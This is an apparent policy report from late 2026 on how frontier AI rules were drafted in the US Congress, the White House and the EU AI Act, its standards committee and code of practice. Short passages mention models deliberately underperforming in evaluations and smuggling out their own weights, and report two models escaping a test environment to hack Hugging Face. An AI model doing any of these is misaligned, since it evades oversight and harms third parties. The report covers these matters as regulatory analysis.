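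One proposal does trace back to the companies. In September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) welcomed the big labs' calls for regulation and singled out the suggestion of placing independent monitors inside the labs. He wanted a law to require this of every company, but did not say who had suggested it.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D) and Celeste Maloy (R), goes furthest. The three had released an outline on November 19. Government evaluators would work inside the labs and test models before release and before internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

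It is also the first bill to deal directly with the pace of AI development. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department body, could require labs to set limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on the resources they put into development, and to stay within those limits. It could also require "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim, Irwin and Ford read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

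The closest equivalent in a lab's framework was the pause that Anthropic dropped from its scaling policy in February. A law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, the condition the company said was missing. Amodei had been writing about pacing that autumn, so the sponsors may have taken the idea from him, from his critics, or from neither.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, apart from the Commerce Secretary's emergency power to halt a model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call this delay the bill's biggest problem because the technology is moving so fast.

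### How preemption changed between June and December

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors said they had narrowed preemption in July, and the new clause was narrower in subject matter. It covered three topics (transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting) and left states free to protect minors, apply general laws and regulate how businesses use AI. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, welcomed the narrower clause in a statement on Capitol Releases. But the July clause has no end date, while the June draft's preemption would have ended after three years.

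The California, New York and Illinois laws regulate little beyond those three topics, and Hashim expected all three laws to fall. That month, ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected to the clause and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

| Version | Who drafted it | Who checks the labs | What happens to state frontier laws |
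|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June 4 | Obernolte and Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Blocked for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 22 text | Obernolte and Trahan | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest labs | Blocked on three topics, with no end date |
| Anthropic's draft, published October 16 | Anthropic | Evaluators who certify themselves | Blocked on much the same topics, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
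| FRONTIER Act, revised, by December 4 | Trahan | Independent verification organizations | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, early December | Schiff | Independent verification organizations | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft, early December | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the labs | Stronger laws survive |

The advocacy groups asked Congress in writing to keep stronger state laws, and the December bills do keep them. If the standard is a dated request followed by a changed draft, their influence on the FRONTIER Act is better documented than Anthropic's on any federal bill. Party politics could also explain the change. The preemption clause disappeared from a version that Trahan released without the Republican who had co-written it, and Democrats had just won control of the next Congress. Preemption could return in exchange for Republican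 votes.

None of the three proposals is law. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

### The White House accord

While Congress was drafting bills, the Trump administration returned to voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026).

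On December 3 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

This round is more specific than the 2023 White House commitments, which had no deadlines or auditors. It would also put auditors in place a year before Illinois's law first requires one. But it is no more binding, and the labs are promising audits while Congress is still deciding what an audit should cover.

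The deadlines are also in an awkward order. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the auditors are supposed to have their contracts. Auditors who sign in December will agree to check the companies against rules that do not yet exist, and the companies will be choosing their auditors just when they have the most reason to want a say in those rules.

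## The EU AI Act and its technical standards

The European Union had a binding law for AI labs more than a year before California did. The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Those duties take up little more than a page. Companies fought over their content, but the brevity may have helped companies as much as any edit, because codes and technical standards supply the detail and companies help write both.

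### A proposal with no rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed the Act in April 2021. The draft classified AI by use. It banned a few uses, put strict duties on "high-risk" ones such as hiring and policing, and left most others alone. A model that could both write poems and rank job applicants had no obvious place in this scheme.

The Council, which represents the member governments, and the elected Parliament can both amend a Commission proposal. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace the Council's text through its rotating presidencies. Slovenia's version excluded general-purpose AI unless somebody sold or used it for a purpose the Act covered. France added duties for systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and the Czech Republic proposed that high-risk general-purpose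 systems meet every high-risk duty. The Council's agreed position of December 2022 left the Commission to adapt the requirements later. Bitkom (2022), a German industry association, objected that such a central question should not be left to the Commission, the EU's administrative arm.

### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

In September 2022, two months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper on the Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published the white paper after a freedom of information request. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not itself high-risk, although people could use it in high-risk ways.

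The company described its own precautions at length, such as telling users that they were dealing with an AI, and appeared to suggest that these should keep its systems out of the high-risk category. It was offering its voluntary practices as a reason not to regulate. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that companies boast about their safety measures but refuse when lawmakers propose to make them "a regulatory floor".

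OpenAI got much of what it wanted. It had asked legislators to scrap an amendment that would have made generative AI high-risk if its output could pass for human work, and the text Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not contain that amendment. It had also argued that drafting job descriptions or exam questions should not count as high-risk, and legislators later added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions.

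The drafts changed after OpenAI's requests, but OpenAI may not have caused the changes. Microsoft and Google, which had far larger lobbying operations, were also arguing that duties should fall on whoever applies a model to a risky use. OpenAI says policymakers had asked for its views.

### Parliament's duties and the companies' edits

After ChatGPT's release, the two members leading the European Parliament's work on the Act proposed in March 2023 to treat systems like it as high-risk. *Byte by byte* (2023), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 67 meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered that month. Of the 277 they registered in 2023 up to mid-October, 185 were with companies or trade associations.

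Parliament then settled on lighter duties for "foundation models", a Stanford term for models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Under its new Article 28b, providers would have to show the authorities the foreseeable risks to health, rights, the environment and democracy. Makers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Stanford researchers found that providers largely did not meet these requirements, so Parliament was asking for more than labs already did.

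The companies lobbied the governments. Microsoft asked them to remove references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed the copyright disclosure requirement. Meta sent a 134-page table of each institution's text, with "Meta's suggestion" in the column meant for the negotiators' agreed wording.

Microsoft and Google disagreed when negotiators considered a stricter tier for the most capable models. Microsoft wanted the Act to cover only that tier, while Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier. Microsoft's paper is dated October 13, four days before the plan for the tier became public.

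### France, Germany and Italy propose self-regulation

Verfassungsblog (2023) described the stricter tier as including red-teaming before release and outside audits afterwards. Agreement seemed close in late October, but at a meeting on November 9, France, Germany and Italy opposed rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives ended the meeting two hours early.

On November 18, the German, French and Italian governments circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), a Reuters report, developers would write model cards "based on best practices within the developers community". A governance body could write guidelines and check the cards, and there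 would be no sanctions at first. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* adds that the governments tied the code to principles the G7 countries had just agreed.

This is the clearest case in the EU of governments proposing that the industry's own practices become the rule. The pressure came mainly from European companies. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany feared that regulation would stop them from catching up with American rivals. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and co-founding adviser to Mistral, argued that Parliament's text would effectively ban European language models.

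### The December compromise

The Commission offered a compromise on November 19, and the Spanish presidency sent the governments a version of it nine days later. In the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the presidency assured them that the compromise contained "only very limited obligations" and introduced codes of practice. A footnote called for a mention of model cards. The negotiators reached a deal on the night of December 8. The table compares the compromise with the resulting Act.

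| | Presidency compromise, November 28 | Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for systemic risk | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Duty to evaluate models | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | Describe it in the documentation, where applicable | Required for models with systemic risk |
| Systemic risks to assess | Those from release and use | Those from development, release and use |
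| Effect of following an approved code | Presumption of conformity | A way to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists |

Most of these changes made the law stricter for the leading labs and easier for everyone else. Agence Europe judged that Parliament's approach had prevailed. France, Germany and Italy had wanted codes in place of rules. The deal kept the codes, but as a way of complying with binding duties, and it included fines.

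### Articles 53, 55 and 56 in plain words

Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including test results, for regulators on request. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. They need a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk.

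Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with "adequate" cybersecurity. The article is far less specific than a lab's safety framework. It has no capability thresholds, no rule for when to stop development or deployment, and no requirement for an outside evaluator.

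Article 56 requires the Commission's AI Office to encourage codes of practice covering these duties. The office may invite providers and national authorities to help draft them, while civil society and academics "may support the process". If no adequate code was ready by August 2, 2025, the Commission could write common rules itself. That gave labs a reason to cooperate, since they would have had no part in drafting the Commission's rules.

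The next table sets some of these duties, and some that legislators left out, beside what companies had promised or asked for.

| Subject | Companies' position before the deal | The outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming the most capable models | Seven American companies had promised red-teaming at the White House | Required |
| Security of models | The same companies had promised to protect model weights | Required |
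| Serious incidents | They had promised to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments | Required, to the AI Office |
| Summary of training content | Google, Microsoft and Meta opposed copyright disclosure | Required |
| High-risk status by default | OpenAI, Microsoft and Google opposed it | Dropped |
| Independent experts | Microsoft asked to delete them | Not required |
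| Unreleased models | Microsoft asked for an exemption | Exempt while used only for research and development |
| Environmental impact | Google and Meta objected, and Microsoft preferred "energy efficiency" | Reports on energy efficiency |

The companies got the most of what they wanted on who checks their compliance and which models the rules cover. They lost on training data disclosure, possibly because publishers, musicians and other rightsholders wanted it as much as the companies opposed it. The red-teaming and security duties, which were closest to the companies' existing promises, seem to have caused the least conflict.

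### Why legislators left out the detail

EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Legislators state essential requirements, such as that toys must be safe, and private standards bodies work out the tests. Natalia Giorgi of the European Trade Union Confederation objects to handing decisions about fundamental rights to these bodies, but accepts that laws would be even more complex if they contained every technical detail.

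Frontier AI also had little settled practice to codify, so a statute that fixed particular tests in 2023 would have become outdated. When the negotiators met in December 2023, Anthropic's scaling policy was less than three months old and OpenAI had not yet published its framework. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Laura Caroli calls AI safety for frontier models a nascent field and traces the idea of the code to standard-setting.

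Politics mattered at least as much. On November 15, three days before the joint paper, Parliament's co-negotiator Brando Benifei said that moving the rules on foundation models out of the Act might unblock the talks, but that delegating was "not the desired scenario". Spain's presidency was about to end and European elections were due in June. Both sides could agree to briefly stated duties, with the detail to follow.

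### How the standards committee works

Harmonised standards matter most for the Act's high-risk systems. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations with a joint AI committee called JTC 21, for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Labs' general-purpose models come under the code of practice for now, but Articles 53 and 55 let providers rely on a code only until a harmonised standard is published. A standard for these models would therefore replace the code.

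Companies, academics and campaign groups join JTC 21 through national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany and AFNOR in France, which usually charge a fee. Experts in five working groups write the drafts by consensus, speaking for themselves or their employers. Each national body then agrees a position with its members, and the national delegations vote. Four groups representing workers, consumers, small businesses and the environment receive EU money to take part but have no vote. The Commission then decides whether to accept the standard.

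No public list of JTC 21's members exists, and the rules forbid participants from revealing who else takes part. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) tried to count them by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then adding people named in others' posts and in conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society.

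The Commission puts the true total at more than 200, so the sample is incomplete. The group sees no reason to suspect bias in who reports membership online, but consultants have more to gain from advertising it than most academics do, so the corporate share may be somewhat too high. But counts from national committees also show a large industry share. In the Netherlands, 30 of 52 listed members came from industry.

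The group identified current employees of Microsoft, IBM, Amazon, Google and Huawei, but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies most active in European standards are mainly older firms whose offices in many countries let them join several national bodies at once. Microsoft staff regularly head at least three delegations. Heads of delegation must present the position their national body agreed on, but they can influence how the body reaches it.

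Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for years, described how a company's own policy can enter a standard. Drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. Companies submit their internal policies because a standard close to their existing practice costs less to follow. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," he said. They can do this without lobbying legislators, and outsiders cannot compare the drafts.

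### ISO/IEC 42001 and the missed deadline

The best-documented dispute in JTC 21 concerned an international standard the companies already had, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI. A Microsoft employee edited it and was also JTC 21's editor on the same subject. According to an anonymous member of both JTC 21 and the committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, American tech companies pushed hard for JTC 21 to adopt it as the quality management standard under the Act.

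The ISO standard fitted the Act badly because it covers an organisation's processes, whereas the Act regulates products. The two also define risk differently. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that ISO means risk to the organisation, while the Act means risk to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company could have weighed harm to the public against its own lost profit.

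JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line and diverge from it where necessary. Although the companies had more people involved and had the first draft, their standard was not adopted whole. The argument still delayed work on quality management by more than a year, and more than a third of the standards on JTC 21's list remained very similar to international ones. US government standards have played a smaller role. The second draft of the EU code cited cybersecurity standards from NIST, a US federal agency, but Articles 53, 55 and 56 name no outside standard.

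The Commission wanted JTC 21 to finish in 2025, but it did not. The ISO dispute was one reason. The committee had also begun work before the Act's text was final, and nobody had ever used harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights. Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected companies of stalling, but they offered no proof.

The European Commission cited "implementation challenges" when it proposed the Digital Omnibus amendments. These took effect in July 2026 and postponed the first high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force". The duties on general-purpose models stayed in force.

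### Do the engineers have to come from industry?

The Commission accepts that industry holds most of the seats in JTC 21. It calls this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards and says civil society has more experts there than in work on other safety laws. The European Commission (2025) added in its written answers that several EU officials follow the discussions, much more than usual.

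Standards for logging a system's behaviour or testing its accuracy would probably be unworkable if they were written without people who have built such systems. But the Act also leaves standards bodies to define an "acceptable" level of risk to people's rights, and an engineer at Microsoft has no special knowledge of how much discrimination in hiring is acceptable.

More independent experts would help, but taking part takes time and money. *Standards development for the EU AI Act* (White and Larsson, 2025) urges academics to participate much more and names opportunity costs as one reason civil society stays away. Experts usually pay their own travel and hotel bills, and Giorgi describes following the work as a full-time job. An anonymous officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people there follow the work and at most five write the text.

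## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but European standards take years to write. Rather than wait for JTC 21 to settle what the Act would mean for labs, the Commission's AI Office recruited thirteen independent experts to draft a code of practice. They took eleven months, and the Commission published the code on July 10, 2025. Prović (2025) writes in *From Code to Compliance* that the safety framework the code requires "mirrors" the policies that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had already drawn up. Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office, which ran the drafting.

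### Who wrote it

The experts split into four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models. The other three covered risk assessment, technical safeguards and internal company governance, respectively, for models with systemic risk. Their chairs were the AI researcher Matthias Samwald, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

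None of the three worked for a lab, but they could pick up the labs' ideas without being lobbied. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, had led the 2023 paper on frontier regulation that lab staff helped write. Rishi Bommasani, another vice-chair, had led work on the Stanford transparency index that SB 53's sponsors cited.

More than 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on successive drafts of the code, in writing and in workshops. Companies that make models also had their own "provider workshops", which the introduction to the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists among the channels for comments on the last round of drafting.

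### What changed between the drafts

The first draft came out in November 2024, the second on December 19 and the third on March 11, 2025. In a confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" that threatened AI innovation in the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

The drafters cut the safety and security commitments from sixteen in the third draft to ten in the final text. Some of that reduction probably comes from merging, but the law firm Paul Weiss also found, in *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*, that the final text gives less detail on what a risk framework should contain and relies more on general principles. The copyright chapter became stricter. According to Freshfields' *The final General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters replaced promises of "best efforts" with unqualified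 commitments.

The list of systemic risks changed between drafts. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, CBRN weapons, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. The third required companies to assess only four and left discrimination among the risks they could consider. In March 2025 several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act protested that this made the protection of fundamental rights optional. The final text partly addressed their objection. Signatories must now work through five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and decide which are systemic for their model. But the final text keeps the shorter compulsory list, and its four risks are close to the ones the labs were already tracking: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

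External evaluation was a gain for the companies' critics. Microsoft had asked governments in 2023 to delete references to independent experts, and the Act does not require any, but the code's drafters put them back. Signatories must have qualified outside evaluators test a model before release, unless the model is no riskier than another that has already passed or the company looks for evaluators and fails to find any, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Companies had an obvious interest in that exception, though a shortage of evaluators would explain it equally well. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that took part in the drafting, wrote in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that it wanted more detail on external evaluations.

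The easier terms for smaller firms came from the legislators, who asked for simplified compliance in the Act's recitals. The drafters were still refining their approach to proportionality in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). In the final version, a small company can put less detail in its reports, make one board member responsible for oversight instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but it still has to do the tests. This partly answers the complaint that "best practices" written by big firms squeeze out small ones, but it also means that a small company with a very capable model can tell the regulator less about that model.

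The final text protects whistleblowers less than earlier drafts did, and mostly points to an existing EU directive. Prović notes that the directive probably would not cover employees outside the EU, such as those in the United States, where most of the leading labs are. A promise not to retaliate remains only as one example of a "healthy risk culture".

### The safety chapter, step by step

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) sets out a sequence of steps for companies that resembles the one in Anthropic's scaling policy. A lab would follow these steps if, for example, it were about to release a model that had become very good at biology.

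The lab's management must approve a written framework at least two weeks before the release. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The framework describes the lab's risk tiers, the safeguards each tier would require, and whether governments or other outsiders have any say in a decision to go ahead. The lab must also estimate when it will build a model beyond the highest tier it has reached.

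The lab then works out how the model could cause harm, for example by helping an amateur make a pathogen. It tests the model with methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", such as red-teaming or trials that measure how much the model helps people with a task. Testers must push the model as hard as a real attacker would, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations, which is useful because a lab racing a competitor will be tempted to give its testers much less time.

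The lab uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a label such as "moderate" rather than a number. The lab adds a safety margin for what the tests may have missed, compares the result with its tiers, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the lab must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It may have to withdraw a model that is already on the market.

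The code contains the nearest thing to a pause rule in any document that a law in force relies on. The rule makes no exception for a lab whose competitors are reckless. Anthropic signed the code, and in February 2026 it removed the implied promise to stop from its own policy. Signing the code and removing the promise conflict less than they appear to, because the code sets no level of acceptable risk. Each lab defines "acceptable" for itself and justifies the definition to the AI Office. A lab that wants to keep up with its rivals can define it loosely, and the AI Office would then have to show that the justification fails.

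Labs can mostly choose their own safeguards against misuse. They can filter what goes in and out of the model, train it to refuse, or release it to vetted users first, as long as the result is appropriate and holds up against jailbreaks. The security rules are firmer. A lab has to protect its weights at least against a non-state team of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. It also has to protect them against insiders, which under the code include a model that smuggles out its own weights. An appendix lists specific measures, such as a register of every device that stores the weights, but a lab can replace a measure with another that achieves the same aim. The security rules do not apply to a model that is weaker than one anybody can download.

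Before release, the lab sends the AI Office a model report, or an interim version if the AI Office accepts that the lab is acting in good faith. The report must explain why the risk is acceptable and what would make that explanation no longer hold. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can see what the model did as well as its scores. It also outlines the lab's development plans for the next six months. The lab updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, unless little has changed or a better model is imminent. The lab publishes only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

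The lab's duties continue after release. It must give independent researchers free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not punish them for what they publish if they follow basic rules, and it normally cannot delay publication for more than 30 business days.

The deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Theft of model weights falls under the five-day rule even if no one is hurt, unlike in California and New York.

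### Where the drafters followed the labs and where they went further

The table sets the chapter beside version 2.2 of Anthropic's scaling policy, which was in force when the Commission published the code.

| | Anthropic's policy, version 2.2 | Safety and Security chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of danger | Anthropic chooses them | Each company chooses them, but must cover four named risks |
| When to test again | After a fourfold rise in effective compute or six months of improvements | At points each company sets, with a full assessment before release |
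| If the safeguards are not ready | Reduce the risk by other means or hold back, with an exception for careless rivals | Do not proceed, with no exception for rivals |
| Outside testing | Input from outside experts | Independent evaluators, with two exceptions |
| Whom security must stop | Non-state attackers, but not sophisticated insiders | Non-state attackers and insiders |
| Who sees the evidence | Anthropic decides what to publish | The AI Office, almost unredacted, and the public in summary |

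The code takes its order of steps from the labs' own safety frameworks and, like them, lets labs set their own risk thresholds. Most of its additions give outsiders a way to see the evidence or test the model. Anthropic already had pre-defined risk thresholds in 2023, although Prović names them as something the code added. The code added the requirement that a lab defend its thresholds to a regulator.

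On manipulation, the code may have influenced the labs rather than the other way round. OpenAI's 2023 trial framework scored models for persuasion, but the company dropped the category when it revised the framework in April 2025. Three months later the code made harmful manipulation one of the four compulsory risks, and in September 2025 Google DeepMind added a critical capability level for it to its framework. Google DeepMind had already been studying the subject for some time, so the order of events is only weak evidence that the code influenced it. But the drafters were plainly not just copying the latest versions of the labs' frameworks.

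The code's definitions give the labs a less obvious influence. The glossary defines "best practice" as whatever providers of the most capable models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk, so the term's meaning can change with the labs' common practice without any amendment to the code. The drafters partly guarded against this by tying the more important duties to the "state of the art", which they define as going beyond best practice and which includes outside research. But the two standards may differ less than they appear to, because the labs do much of the research themselves.

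### A study of industry precedents

In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the sixteen safety and security commitments in the code's third draft with companies' public documents. For each measure, they collected relevant passages from the safety frameworks, model cards and similar texts of more than a dozen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. They found relevant quotes from at least five companies for most of the measures.

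The companies that complained of overreach can't easily argue that the drafters invented a measure if five or more firms had already written something relevant to it. A minority of measures have less support, most likely those that impose duties toward a regulator, because a company writing a voluntary policy has little reason to promise reports to the AI Office.

The study doesn't show that the drafters copied anyone, and Stelling and colleagues don't claim that it does. A matching passage in a company's framework could have reached the code through a working group member, or both could come from a common source such as the Seoul commitments. Prović describes building on that international consensus as a drafting principle. A relevant quote also doesn't show that a company has an equivalent practice. A company that "may consult outside experts" has addressed external evaluation without promising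 any. Five companies out of more than a dozen are also still a minority.

The mapping covers the third draft, so its counts do not carry over to the shorter final text.

### Complaints from both sides

Before the code was final, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl published an investigation of its drafting. They concluded that "Big Tech enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that they accused Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI of having privileged access.

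The Commission's own drafts mention the separate workshops with the companies. The drafters needed to know which measures labs could carry out, and that is hard to learn in a meeting of 1,000 people. It is less clear how much this access influenced the code. The third draft's shorter risk list and less detailed treatment of frameworks suited the companies, while the external evaluators and the firmer copyright chapter did not.

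The companies also had leverage because signing was voluntary. A code that the biggest labs rejected would have embarrassed the Commission. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* reports that some people in the EU saw the companies' support as a vote on the Commission's political agenda. President Trump had also criticized the EU's AI rules. Such pressure gives drafters a reason to soften a text even without lobbying.

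Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) make a broader criticism in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, published in the peer-reviewed journal Internet Policy Review. They compare the code with the AI Act and with ethics guidelines that an EU expert group wrote in 2019, coding passages from all three along eight dimensions, such as who counts as responsible, what the risks are and what future each text presents as desirable.

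Oleart and Flores Moleón found a shift between the 2019 guidelines and the code. The guidelines gave a role to citizens and civil society and warned that ethics could never be reduced to ticking boxes. Under the code, companies design the framework, monitor the risks and write the reports, with the AI Office supervising. Trust comes from documents rather than public debate. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that technology companies have become "co-stewards" of regulation, and that this risks regulatory capture.

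The description of who does what is accurate and fits the glossary's definition of best practice very well, but it is weaker as evidence of capture. They study finished texts, so the method can't show who asked for a provision or what the drafters rejected, and on lobbying they cite earlier studies, some of them Oleart's own. They also overstate how narrow the code is. They write that it manages technical risk without addressing environmental impact, but the safety chapter lists the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power among the risks that signatories must draw on when deciding what is systemic. It would have been fairer to criticize the code for not requiring signatories to assess any of these in full.

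They cite Schaake's 2024 work for the view that Big Tech threatens democracy, and Schaake chaired the working group that wrote the code's governance rules. Her role doesn't refute their argument, since a critic of the industry can still end up writing rules that suit it, but it makes it harder to believe that the industry simply wrote the code.

The companies complained that the code went beyond the Act. On external evaluation, it does go beyond the Act's text. The counterargument is that the Act requires companies to evaluate models to the state of the art, and the drafters had to specify what that involves.

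### Who signed

The Commission's page for *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European firms such as Aleph Alpha. Many of the smaller firms may never have to use the safety chapter. The drafters expected it to apply to 5 to 15 providers at a time, according to Prović, although the Act's compute threshold would have covered about 33 models in mid-2025.

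Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It called the changes on copyright overreach. xAI's choice suggests that the safety chapter, which had the most precedents in the labs' own documents, was easier to accept than the copyright chapter, where rightsholders had pushed hardest against the companies.

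Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the scope of the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba are not listed as signatories either.

A company that refuses to sign the code must still comply with the Act, and it may have to follow the code's content as well. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects a provider either to have signed or to be complying with the three chapters "another way". If that is how officials see it, Meta's models are judged by roughly the same standard as Google's, and by not signing Meta has given up its place in the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories and the AI Office discuss how to apply the code.

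### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order companies to fix a problem or take a model off the market, and fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Two days before these powers began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its existing safety work matched the code.

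In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU found out from a company blog post.

The New York Times described the hack as a murky area for enforcement, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). But the code's signatories promise to track and report serious incidents over a model's whole life, including development, and to isolate models so that they cannot escape. OpenAI signed the code, but it isn't clear that the Commission could fine a company for breaking a promise that goes beyond the Act.

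On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk. Mätzler says the office's supervision had been very cooperative until then. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, whether they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

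These are still only questions. An open letter from three civil society groups, joined by Stuart Russell and other researchers, urged EU leaders to follow these questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and the removal of models. The Commission is preparing for long cases. According to Rijo (2026), in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*, draft rules from October would let six kinds of investigative step each restart the five-year time limit for fines, up to a maximum of ten years.

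The letter also pointed out that the heaviest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. The New York Times reported that the AI Office's safety unit had about 40 people. They have to judge whether each lab's definition of acceptable risk is good enough, starting from evidence in the lab's own report.

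## Model cards and red-teaming in law

Regulators in Brussels and readers in California learn about a new model mostly from a document its developer wrote. This kind of document, the model card, began in 2018 as a proposal for a record of one or two pages, not for regulators. It has since entered the law more completely than any other practice the labs follow, and California's law mentions it by name. Red-teaming has entered the law less fully. Seven companies promised it at the White House in July 2023, and three months later President Biden ordered companies to report their results, but President Trump cancelled that order in January 2025. Of the American and European laws in force, only the EU's requires developers to do the testing.

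### The two-page model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained model should publish a short record with it. Eight of the paper's nine authors had Google addresses, so this idea also came largely from inside a company, though well before any lab had a safety framework.

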